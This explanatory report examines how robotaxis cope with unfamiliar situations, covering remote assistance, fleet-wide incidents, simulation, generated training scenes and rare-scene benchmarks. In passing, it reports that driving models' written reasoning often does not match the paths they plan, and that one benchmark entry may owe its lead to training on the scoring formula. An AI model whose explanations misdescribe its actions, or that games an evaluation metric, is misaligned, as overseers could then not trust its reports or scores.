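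Waymo's remote agents cannot steer or brake. The company has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says they have never used it outside training. May Mobility's staff can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it goes beyond its normal limits. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

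All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. The best-known figures are still Cruise's. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that this was how often the cars opened a remote-assistance session, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked at them. He said that staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible. At the middle of each range, the help averages about 34 seconds per session, which is 3 percent of the 19 minutes or so that a car takes to drive 3.75 miles at 12 mph.

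Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen "materially" but gives no number, and the rate can't be worked out from its staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly 340 miles of driving per agent per hour. Agents who spent a minute on each request and never paused could answer one for about every six miles driven. If they were idle most of the time, the cars might need an answer only once in hundreds of miles.

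Waymo also says that its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This suggests that the cars send requests early and often, as expected from a detector set to accept many false alarms. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on human help. Markey also asked for a count of the answers that changed what a car did, which would be more useful.

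Remote help is unlikely to explain much of Waymo's low crash rate. When another driver runs a red light, the car has a second or two to react, and Waymo says it did not design the cars' requests for help as a way to avoid collisions. The cars therefore drive well in ordinary traffic mostly without human help. Remote staff matter more in unfamiliar situations, which crash rates hardly measure.

### Koopman's four conditions

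Koopman lists four conditions for safe remote assistance. The car must detect when it needs help, the helper must understand the scene, there must be enough time and authority to act, and something must keep the helper's mistakes from causing harm.

Waymo's cars do not always request help when they need it. The car that drove over a lit firework on July 4, 2026, kept going until it stalled at another intersection. Waymo partly attributed the freeway incidents of May 2026 to its software not recognising the construction zone, in which case nothing would have prompted the software to request help. Elliot Slade, whose car swerved through the cones, pressed the support button himself. He told the New York Times that nobody answered until the car had left the freeway.

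To understand the scene, a remote helper may need to know what happened before the car requested help. A live picture may not show the "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, or whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit. Koopman estimates that a helper may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. In the Cruise dragging case, staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving again by then.

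If a car is in a safe place, it can wait until a person is able to help. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. But Waymo told Markey in a letter that its software is designed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed that one occurred. After the Cruise crash, Koopman advised waiting for a person before moving. Waymo's letter does not explain how a car would make sure nobody was underneath it.

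The school bus incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, shows why it is hard to guard against a helper's mistakes. All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but the Waymo car accepted the wrong answer that the bus had no active signals. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something its software could not determine with confidence. Koopman gives the similar example of a helper who misreads the colour of a traffic light.

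In his report, Markey asks whether the helper in the Austin case lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. But the NTSB says this agent was in Novi, Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation. Four other vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo stopped and before the agent replied. This may have made the bus look inactive, though the investigators have not yet determined the cause.

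### When the traffic lights went out

A pool of helpers works because the cars normally need them at different times. Suppose 800 cars each need help 2 percent of the time. If their difficulties are unrelated, about 16 will need it at any moment, and very rarely more than 30. If one event raises the share needing help to 20 percent, 160 cars will need it at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

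Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, and the Star and some other accounts were wrong to report nearly 1,600 frozen cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

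At least three Waymos still hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline.

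Smith suggested soon afterwards that the cause might have been a phone network failure, cars rejecting the advice they received, or the company managing the queue badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut did knock out cellular networks, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

A backlog of help requests can form quickly. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute, waits are short when 90 arrive, but when 120 arrive the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour it contains 600 requests, and a car that sends a new one will wait six minutes. Meanwhile, the stationary cars cause congestion, which can trigger requests from other cars.

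Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits the timeline, since the cars had handled the same kind of intersection for hours. One dark signal was a familiar situation with a known response. The number of dark signals at once was unusual, and the company could detect that but a single car could not.

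It was also foreseeable. Koopman and Widen had described robotaxis stranded in groups after a concert overloaded the phone network, and asked in 2024 what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic lights. Cars with the same software tend to react alike, as the two that hit the same towed pickup did. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told Yoshida that a 98 percent success rate is not good enough for a fleet of 1,000 cars, because about 20 would still be in trouble. He recommends a full rehearsal on the streets, like the emergency drills that airports must hold every three years.

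Waymo has since added an alert that triggers when cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals suddenly rise, which in effect detects an unfamiliar situation across the fleet. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there "don't even need to reach out" about dark signals, a Waymo manager told a city hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

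If the cars can now cross such intersections safely without asking for confirmation, they already had most of the necessary skill in December, and the confirmations were an extra precaution. Waymo says it introduced them early in its deployment out of caution. But if the helpers often told a car to wait, they were supplying part of the judgement. Waymo has not published how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a helper, or how often the helper said no. Even if helpers said no only once in every 1,000 crossings, their answer would have mattered at seven of them.

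The power cut showed that Waymo's "advice" could work as permission to proceed. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its software keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a reply. It told the regulator in a filing that cars uncertain about a dark signal wait until an agent has dealt with their request. Both statements can be true if the software decides to stay put, but then the car cannot complete its trip without a person's help.

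### The Fourth of July

Waymo had more warning of the next large jam. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront on July 4, 2026, for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Reports of stalled Waymos still began more than two hours before the show, according to The Star. Some cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

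A line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers farther back gradually realized that the Waymos were not moving and overtook them one by one. Drivers should usually wait behind a line of waiting cars, so each Waymo may have been responding correctly to the car ahead even though the whole line was stuck. The president of the city's firefighters' union had already described such chain reactions, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

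Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. Human drivers were caught in the same traffic, so the cars' software was not the only cause. Waymo has not published a count of stops and help requests like the one for the power cut, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to request help, requested it and waited, or received advice they could not use. Once a battery was empty, remote advice could not have moved the car, and the service depended on people who could reach it in person.

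The jam is therefore weaker evidence than the power cut about how much the software needs remote assistants, but it shows that the service as a whole still needs people on the street, and that sending them in advance is not enough if they cannot get to the cars. For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco kept robotaxis out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 am to 6 pm on three days but still allowed taxis, Uber and Lyft, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

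## Can simulation and larger models prepare a car for what it has never met?

Remote staff and tow crews deal with an unfamiliar situation only after a car is in it, and developers would rather prepare the software beforehand. They can make rare events common in simulation, generate scenes that no car has recorded, or give the car a model that has learned about much more than driving. Each approach has improved test results, but there appears to be no published evidence that any has reduced failures on the road.

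### Making dangerous encounters common

A simulator can stage a dangerous cut-in every minute, while a car on the road might go months without meeting one. But any car would crash far more often in such a simulator than on the road. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for this by giving a crash less weight the more the simulator exaggerated the frequency of the events that led to it.

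Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Let C(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 if it does not. After n simulated scenarios, the estimated crash rate is

P ≈ (1/n) × [C(x_1) × p(x_1)/q(x_1) + … + C(x_n) × p(x_n)/q(x_n)].

Suppose that a car meets a dangerous cut-in once every 100,000 miles, crashes in one out of 100 of them, and never crashes otherwise. It then has one crash per 10 million miles, and its engineers would need a billion road miles to observe about 100 crashes. If the simulator produces a cut-in in half of all miles, 20,000 simulated miles contain 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is

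100 × 0.00002 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 10 million.

This is as precise as the road test, with 50,000 times fewer miles.

Drivers in real traffic can make many manoeuvres at any moment, and engineers can't easily work out by hand which ones a simulation should make more likely. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes a neural network trained to choose them. The simulated cars mostly behaved like the drivers in recorded traffic, but at critical moments the network made a dangerous manoeuvre more likely. To reduce the curse of rarity, the researchers removed the uncritical moments from the network's training data and joined the rest together. They then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

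With that speedup, the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000, if the traffic model were accurate. If drivers cut in twice as often as p(x) implies, the estimated crash rate will be half the true one. This kind of error tends to occur in models fitted to everyday driving.

Events that the simulator never produces are a bigger problem, because the estimated crash rate leaves them out. Suppose the car in the example also hits every pickup towed backwards and out of line, and meets one every 10 million miles. Its true crash rate doubles to two per 10 million miles, but the estimate from a simulator without such pickups would still be one, with the same narrow margin of error. Accelerated testing is therefore a very efficient way to measure how a car handles known dangers, such as other drivers who brake or swerve, but it can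 reveal new dangers only if they arise from things the simulated drivers can do.

Simulation can also improve the software. In the closed-loop simulator that Waymo describes, other road users react to what the car does, so the software can try a manoeuvre and learn from the result. A separate AI system, the Critic, searches for poor driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

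### Generating scenes the fleet never recorded

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes instead of replaying recorded ones. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict an elephant or a tornado even if no Waymo car has recorded one.

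Because ordinary video has no lidar data, Waymo trained the model further to produce camera images with matching lidar returns for its own sensors. Engineers can describe the weather or a whole scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or make the car take a different route from the recorded one. Simulators that only reconstruct a recording fail if the new route strays too far from the old one, because the cameras never captured what would be visible from there. The World Model generates the missing views. It can also turn a dashcam video into an estimate of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

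The generated lidar data for the strangest scenes is hard to check, since there may be no real recording of a Waymo passing an elephant to compare it with. If the data is wrong in a consistent way, the software could learn to recognise generated elephants and still miss a real one.

Waymo did not publish any measurement of how these scenes had changed its cars' driving. One of its examples was a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. Being able to generate a flood in simulation therefore does not necessarily mean that a company's cars will respond correctly to a real one. The incident does not show that the generator failed, because the car was on a fast road rather than in a cul-de-sac, and Waymo has not said whether it had trained or tested its software on generated floods by then.

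### What generated scenes add to training

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of generated scenes on one rare object, a truck hauling large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the entire truck. They had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. To adapt their generator to the trucks, they used half rare and half ordinary clips, so that it could still produce normal traffic. They then generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones.

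A detector trained on the real clips alone found one of the 99 labelled views of tree trucks in the test. Trained on the generated clips as well, it found 69, and its accuracy on ordinary objects stayed at about 67 percent.

This is a large gain from a small addition, but the 99 views probably show only a handful of trucks because there are so few real recordings. If the generator was adapted to some of the same trucks, the result overstates how well the detector recognises a tree truck it has never encountered. The experiment also tested only detection, and several of Waymo's failures happened after the car had detected the obstacle.

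Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, start from real events. Many dashcams have recorded something rare, but with only one forward-facing camera, and driving models usually need several views. The researchers' generator works out how the camera moved and then fills in the missing views to the sides and rear. They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, a driving model from Nvidia, and tested it on 53 rare events in a closed-loop simulator:

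| Further training | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary drives and rare events, with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Ordinary drives and rare events, with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |

The generated views were almost as useful as real ones, which matters because cars with a full set of cameras record far fewer rare events than dashcams do. But ordinary driving accounts for 85 percent of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748, and the rare events added only the remaining 0.032. Adding the rare events also cut the collision rate from 11.1 percent to zero, but the percentages in these results look like multiples of 1/18, so the difference may be just two collisions.

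Adding rare scenes from a second source, Waymo's public WOD-E2E collection, raised the score for events with uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of Waymo clips in which a worker or police officer directed traffic. The Nvidia data included 62 such scenes. In this case, adding examples of some rare events did not improve performance on a different kind.

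### Can a generator supply an event nobody requested?

Waymo's engineers asked for a simulated elephant, and Cheng and colleagues knew that tree trucks were a problem before they generated any, so both teams were simulating situations they already had in mind. In Koopman's calculation, the surprises that matter most are those nobody has anticipated.

Dashcams are one way around this, because millions of drivers record events that no engineer has imagined. Someone still has to pick out the videos that matter, but that is easier than inventing the events.

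A generator could also combine objects at random. Simulating 20 seconds of each of the 166 million possible triples of a thousand objects would take about 920,000 hours of driving, or 23 million miles at 25 mph, which is little compared with the tens of billions of miles Waymo has simulated. Generating video takes much more computation than ordinary simulation. Cheng and colleagues report that eight graphics processors produce 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and a lidar at medium resolution. At that rate, with ten frames per second of driving, the 166 million scenes would take roughly 32 million processor-hours, which a company of Alphabet's size could probably afford.

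It would be harder to decide what the car should have done in each scene. A simulator detects collisions automatically, but many of the failures in this record involved no collision. In Koopman's example of a person with a hand on a stop sign, software that grades the car's response has to determine whether the person is a road worker, which is the same judgement the test is meant to check. Waymo's Critic has the same problem, and if it was trained on the same recordings as the driving software, it may have the same gaps. A generator can produce events that nobody requested, but the car's mistakes in them will go unnoticed unless a person or another program recognises them.

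### Models that know about more than driving

When a ball rolls into the street, a driver slows down because a child may follow. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the appeal of large language and vision-language models. Such a model has learned about balls and children from text and pictures unrelated to driving, so it might respond correctly without training on any recording of the event.

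Yu and colleagues conclude that the conflict between slow reasoning and the split-second demands of vehicle control is unresolved. In one experiment, described below, a model took 1.7 seconds to plan a path when it wrote out its reasoning first and 0.2 seconds when it did not. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 feet in 1.7 seconds and about 12 feet in 0.2 seconds.

Waymo handles this with a design it calls "thinking fast and slow". The fast part is the main driving software. The slow part is the vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, which runs alongside the fast part and sends it hints for interpreting a scene, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a collision. Until a hint arrives, the fast part must act safely on its own. Waymo has not published how often the hints change what a car does or how often they are wrong.

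Nvidia's Alpamayo models reason about the scene and plan the car's path in one system. The model takes in camera images, writes out a chain of reasoning, and passes its internal state to a decoder, which produces the path. In principle, an engineer could read the reasoning to find out why the car did what it did.

### How well models do on rare scenes

Several research groups have built public tests from rare scenes. Xu and colleagues built one of them, WOD-E2E, from 4,021 segments of driving. They give the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would come to about 22 hours. For each scene in the test, human raters chose three possible paths and scored them from 0 to 10. The raters took off two points for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault and one point for needless braking or inefficiency.

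A model's path earns the score of whichever rated path it matches best. If a rated path has the score s, the model gets

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where d is its distance from that path divided by the tolerance. At 25 mph or more, the tolerance five seconds ahead is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. A model within the tolerance of a path rated 10 gets the full 10, and one that is 10 percent outside it gets 7.9. The final score is never below 4, even for a model that turns right when every rated path turns left.

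The best entry in the 2025 paper, a vision-language model called Poutine, averaged 7.99. That is above 6, which the raters treated as the minimum for a safe path, but a model could average 8 by scoring 9 in four scenes out of five and the lowest possible score, 4, in the fifth. The paper does not give a score for human drivers.

For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips, about 105 hours, from the driving logs of the robotaxi developer Motional. They kept a clip only if the unusual element changed what the car had to do, so a strange object on the pavement was not enough by itself. Their planning score, from 0 to 100, multiplies a mark for avoiding collisions by a mark for staying on the road and by a weighted average of progress, comfort and similarity to the human driver's path.

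Training a model to explain driving scenes improved its score, but making a model write out its reasoning before planning slowed it down without raising its score. In the most useful experiment, which changed only the training, a model that learned from paths alone scored 65.0. When it was also trained to describe where things were, explain the driver's decision and judge the risks of alternatives, it scored 73.1, even though it wrote no explanations during the test. In a separate comparison, a model that wrote out its reasoning before planning scored 70.2, while a similar model that went straight to the path scored 70.9 and was 8.5 times faster.

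Work zones have given Waymo particular trouble. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of work zones into closed-loop simulations. The planners had trained on a million ordinary driving scenarios and received the exact positions of all objects, so the test did not involve perception. On 2,201 scenes from 17 cities, three learned planners scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100. A planner that follows hand-written rules scored 53.0, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 57.5. The human drivers' paths scored above 90, though partly because the researchers used that score to decide which scenes to keep.

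None of the planners reliably made the lane changes that the cones required. The rule-based planners still handled the unfamiliar layout better than those that imitate drivers, which is surprising because rules written by engineers contributed to the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. A rule such as keeping clear of obstacles applies to cones as well as cars, but a planner that imitates drivers in normal lanes may have learned little that helps when the lane is closed.

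| Test | Rare scenes | Best score | Human or expert reference | Does the car's path affect what happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 | 7.99 out of 10 | None; raters treat 6 as the minimum for a safe path | No |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 | 73.1 out of 100 | The recorded driver's path is the standard and has no separate score | No |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 | 5.06 out of 10 | 10 for the expert's path, by definition | No |
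| Dash2Sim work zones | 2,201 | 57.5 out of 100 | Above 90 | Yes |

### Actions that do not match the reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents the KITScenes LongTail benchmark, which scores the paths that driving models plan. A path like the expert's earns up to 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction up to 4. Leaving the road earns 1 point and a crash earns 0. Alpamayo 2 scored highest, with 5.06. Older end-to-end models that do not reason in words scored between 2.7 and 3.5.

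That result is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks, because the models often planned paths that did not match their written explanations. In one example, a model wrote that part of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then planned a path straight ahead at the same speed. Across ten models, the share of scenes in which the path matched every action in the explanation ranged from 3 to 50 percent, and was 14 percent for Alpamayo 2. This measure is strict, because a single mismatch counts as a failure. On average, 56 percent of Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched.

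In eight of the ten models, the written plan was usually better than the path. When the researchers took the actions from the text and carried them out with a simple model of a moving vehicle, those eight improved. These models could apparently work out the right action but could not turn it into a path. The exceptions were the Alpamayo models, whose paths were better than their explanations.

The expert's driving scored only 5.93 once the researchers had reduced it to the same short list of actions, because labels such as "steer slightly left" lose most of the detail. The score therefore reflects the limit for plans in words rather than how well humans drive.

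Wagner and colleagues also prevented Alpamayo 2's path decoder from using the written reasoning, and the model's score hardly changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. In another test they made the reasoning degenerate into nonsense, and the model still planned mostly sensible paths. Its lead over the older models must therefore come largely from something other than the text, perhaps its training data or what it learned while training to reason. The nuReasoning result supports this conclusion.

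An engineer therefore cannot rely on the explanation to find out why such a car did something, and a sensible explanation does not guarantee a sensible path. A similar question applies to Waymo's hints, because a correct hint helps only if the fast part of the system acts on it.

### What the scores leave out

An open-loop test can miss a steering error that would build up on the road. Suppose a model's path drifts 20 centimetres to the left every second. After five seconds the path is a metre off, which is within WOD-E2E's tolerance at normal speeds, so the model gets full marks. On the road, the car would start its next path from the new position, and unless the model corrected the drift, the car would be a lane off after about 18 seconds. Other road users in an open-loop test also carry on as they did in the recording, even if the model's path cuts them off.

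Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their open-loop score and a closed-loop one, so each score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Distance from the human path had a weaker correlation with the closed-loop score, at −0.45. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because simulating realistic sensor data for every scene would have taken too many resources.

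A public collection of rare scenes also becomes less unfamiliar once models train on it. WOD-E2E includes 2,037 training segments, selected using the same 11 categories as the test segments. A model trained on them may never have encountered the particular flock of birds or fallen scooter in the test, but it has encountered scenes of the same kind. Its score therefore measures how well it handles new instances of known kinds, the mildest grade of unfamiliarity. Poutine also used the test's scoring formula as the reward during training, so part of its lead may come from learning what the formula rewards.

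Huang and colleagues provide a rough measure of the effect. A model trained on another public dataset of mostly ordinary driving scored 52.6 on their rare scenes, while the same design trained on clips from their own collection scored 65.0. Some of the 12-point gap may come from different sensors, but much of it is probably due to familiarity. A test of generalisation should leave a whole kind of event out of the training data, and the work-zone test comes closer to this than the others.

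nuReasoning is also limited by how its scenes were selected. Gemini rated the difficulty of each clip, and human experts checked only the clips it rated as hard. The selection therefore misses any rare event that Gemini misclassified as ordinary driving, and a model built on Gemini might make the same error on the road.

### From better scores to fewer failures

No company appears to have published failure rates for the same cars with and without generated training scenes or a reasoning model. Waymo's crash record can't replace that comparison, because crash rates hardly measure how cars handle rare situations.

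The failures of 2026 don't prove that the methods are ineffective either. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes in November, when the company had both its World Model and vision-language models, but there might have been more incidents without these tools. The retraining on Austin's school buses is a reason for caution, though, because it failed even with real examples. Generated examples of a less well-known danger seem less likely to be enough.

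Waymo does not claim that simulation is enough. It warns that simulations, like human supervisors, might hide novel situations that come up in driverless driving. The flooded road in San Antonio is a good example.

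## What does the long development time show about generalisation?

Driverless cars arrived much later than early demonstrations suggested, and several writers have treated the delay as a warning about AI in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Early demonstrations made driving look nearly solved.
2. Driverless cars then took many more years to reach the public.
3. Unfamiliar situations caused most of that delay.
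4. So skill at a narrow task does not carry over to the open world by itself.
5. So the rest of AI will have a similar delay between impressive demonstrations and dependable products.

The claim about causes matters most. If the delay came from something peculiar to cars, it has little bearing on other AI.

### What a perfect drive proves

In 2013 Andrej Karpathy, who later led the development of Tesla's driving software, rode around Palo Alto in a self-driving car for about half an hour. Nobody had to intervene on highways or streets, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent, according to Electrek (2025).

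Karpathy's perfect ride was weaker evidence of the car's reliability than it felt. If the ride covered 15 miles, the reasoning that RAND applied to deaths lets us be 95 percent confident only that the car fails less often than about once every five miles. A car that failed once every 100 miles on average would complete a ride of that length without a failure 86 percent of the time.

People with more evidence than a single ride were also too optimistic. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes forecasts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project. A reader added another of Urmson's forecasts in the comments.

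| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: "complete autonomy" in Teslas by 2017, and regulators' approval a year later | Tesla's system for private owners was still driver assistance in 2026 |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | None had by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017: owners could safely sleep in their cars in about two years | They could not |
| Urmson, some years before 2019: so many driverless cars by 2020 that his son would not need a licence | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public that year, in one city |
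| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas on the road in 2020 that needed no human attention | Brooks predicted no driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, and there were none |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless cars within five years | Waymo had nearly 4,000 in August 2026 |

Tesla was already mass-producing cars in 2015, so Musk's forecast that year implied that self-driving cars would be mass-produced before 2020. But executives have commercial reasons to sound confident, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what the field believed.

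### A bet on ten cities

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, left a better record of his expectations because he bet money on them. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, some of which also required the service to handle more than half of a city's commutes. In April 2016 he put the chance of reaching ten cities at 60 percent, and by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50 percent.

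He lost. At the deadline he thought that Waymo's service in Phoenix might count and that San Francisco was close. Cruise was also carrying passengers from waiting lists in a few cities, but even a generous count came to only about eight cities.

In 2023, Christiano wrote that he should have said 30 to 40 percent on the same evidence, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. Nearly everyone he talked to had thought 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars had said it seemed crazy. This is a small sample, but it suggests that people in the field did not think driving was nearly solved, despite the demonstrations.

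Christiano then guessed that reaching ten of the 50 largest cities would take about another two and a half years, until early 2026. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in early September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so it had passed ten before then. By November it was in 15, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). A few of these cities are not among the 50 largest, so the exact date it reached ten depends on which cities are counted, but his second forecast was out by months and his first by roughly three years.

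The length of the delay therefore depends on when one starts and stops counting. Work that was forecast to take seven years and took about ten is an ordinary overrun. But the public service in Phoenix opened 25 years after Carnegie Mellon's minivan steered itself most of the way to San Diego. Karpathy objects to saying that self-driving took a decade, because he thinks it isn't finished and won't be until people no longer need a driving licence.

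By that standard, Waymo still has a long way to go. It completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. But Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. At its early 2026 rate of four million miles a week, Waymo was driving about one in every 15,000 of those miles.

### What each nine costs

Karpathy explained the delay to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has reached the first nine, and the next are 99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on. In his experience, each additional nine takes the same amount of work. He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is especially wide where failures have serious consequences.

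Counted per mile, each nine multiplies the distance between failures by ten:

| Miles without a failure | Average miles between failures | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Uber's target for its test cars, which they were far from meeting, was one intervention every 13 miles |
| 99% | 100 | |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles |
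| 99.9999% | 1 million | Waymo's driverless cars had a comparable crash every 781,000 miles up to 2024 |
| 99.99999% | 10 million | |
| 99.999999% | 100 million | Human drivers average one death every 92 million miles |

The comparisons involve different levels of harm, since an intervention is much milder than a death, but the table still shows how far a good demonstration is from a product. Waymo's large advantage over human drivers in crashes is only half a nine, while the gap between Uber's target and the human crash rate is more than four nines.

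Karpathy recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, going from one failure every ten miles to the human crash rate would take 7 to 11 years. This roughly matches what happened after his ride in 2013, but his figures are too imprecise for the match to be strong evidence.

Gaining a nine means removing 90 percent of the remaining failures. In Koopman's calculation, where all kinds of surprise are equally common, this takes the same number of test miles every time, whether that is 230 million with 100 kinds of surprise or 230 billion with 100,000. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal work holds in both cases, though the second requires a thousand times as many miles. If some kinds are rarer than others, engineers find the common ones first and each nine takes more miles than the last. The work can then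 stay constant only if the company tests on a much larger scale each time, or if fixing one failure prevents others. The work needed for each nine therefore depends partly on how well the software generalises.

Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) argues that AI advanced quickly in images and text while self-driving cars seemed stuck because researchers usually score models on average performance, but a car has to match people on their worst performance. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and one death occurs per 100 million miles, people make one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, a reliability of 99.99999999 percent. Vance compares this with a text generator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that reached about 99.997 percent.

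Several readers objected that few of those 100 decisions are matters of life and death, because the next decision can usually correct a bad one. This greatly reduces how reliable each decision has to be. Suppose a driver makes a mistake in one decision out of 1,000 and then has two chances to correct it, each of which fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, only one decision in a billion ends badly, even though each step is only 99.9% reliable.

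A car's decisions often aren't independent, though. A car that has misjudged a scene will probably misjudge it again a tenth of a second later, as Uber's software did for several seconds in Tempe. Vance's figure therefore overstates how reliable each decision has to be, but a good average is still weak evidence of how a car will handle rare cases.

### Were unfamiliar situations really the cause?

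In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames edge cases for the long development time. He had said in a 2016 interview that the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but might not handle snow, a parade or the driving style of New York. He explained that a learned system's performance depends on how closely a new situation resembles its training data. People can reason about a parade even if they have seen few.

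By 2023 Marcus accepted that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but he called it insane to expand everywhere without a solution to edge cases. A Cruise car had just driven into wet concrete, and about ten driverless cars had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their remote staff.

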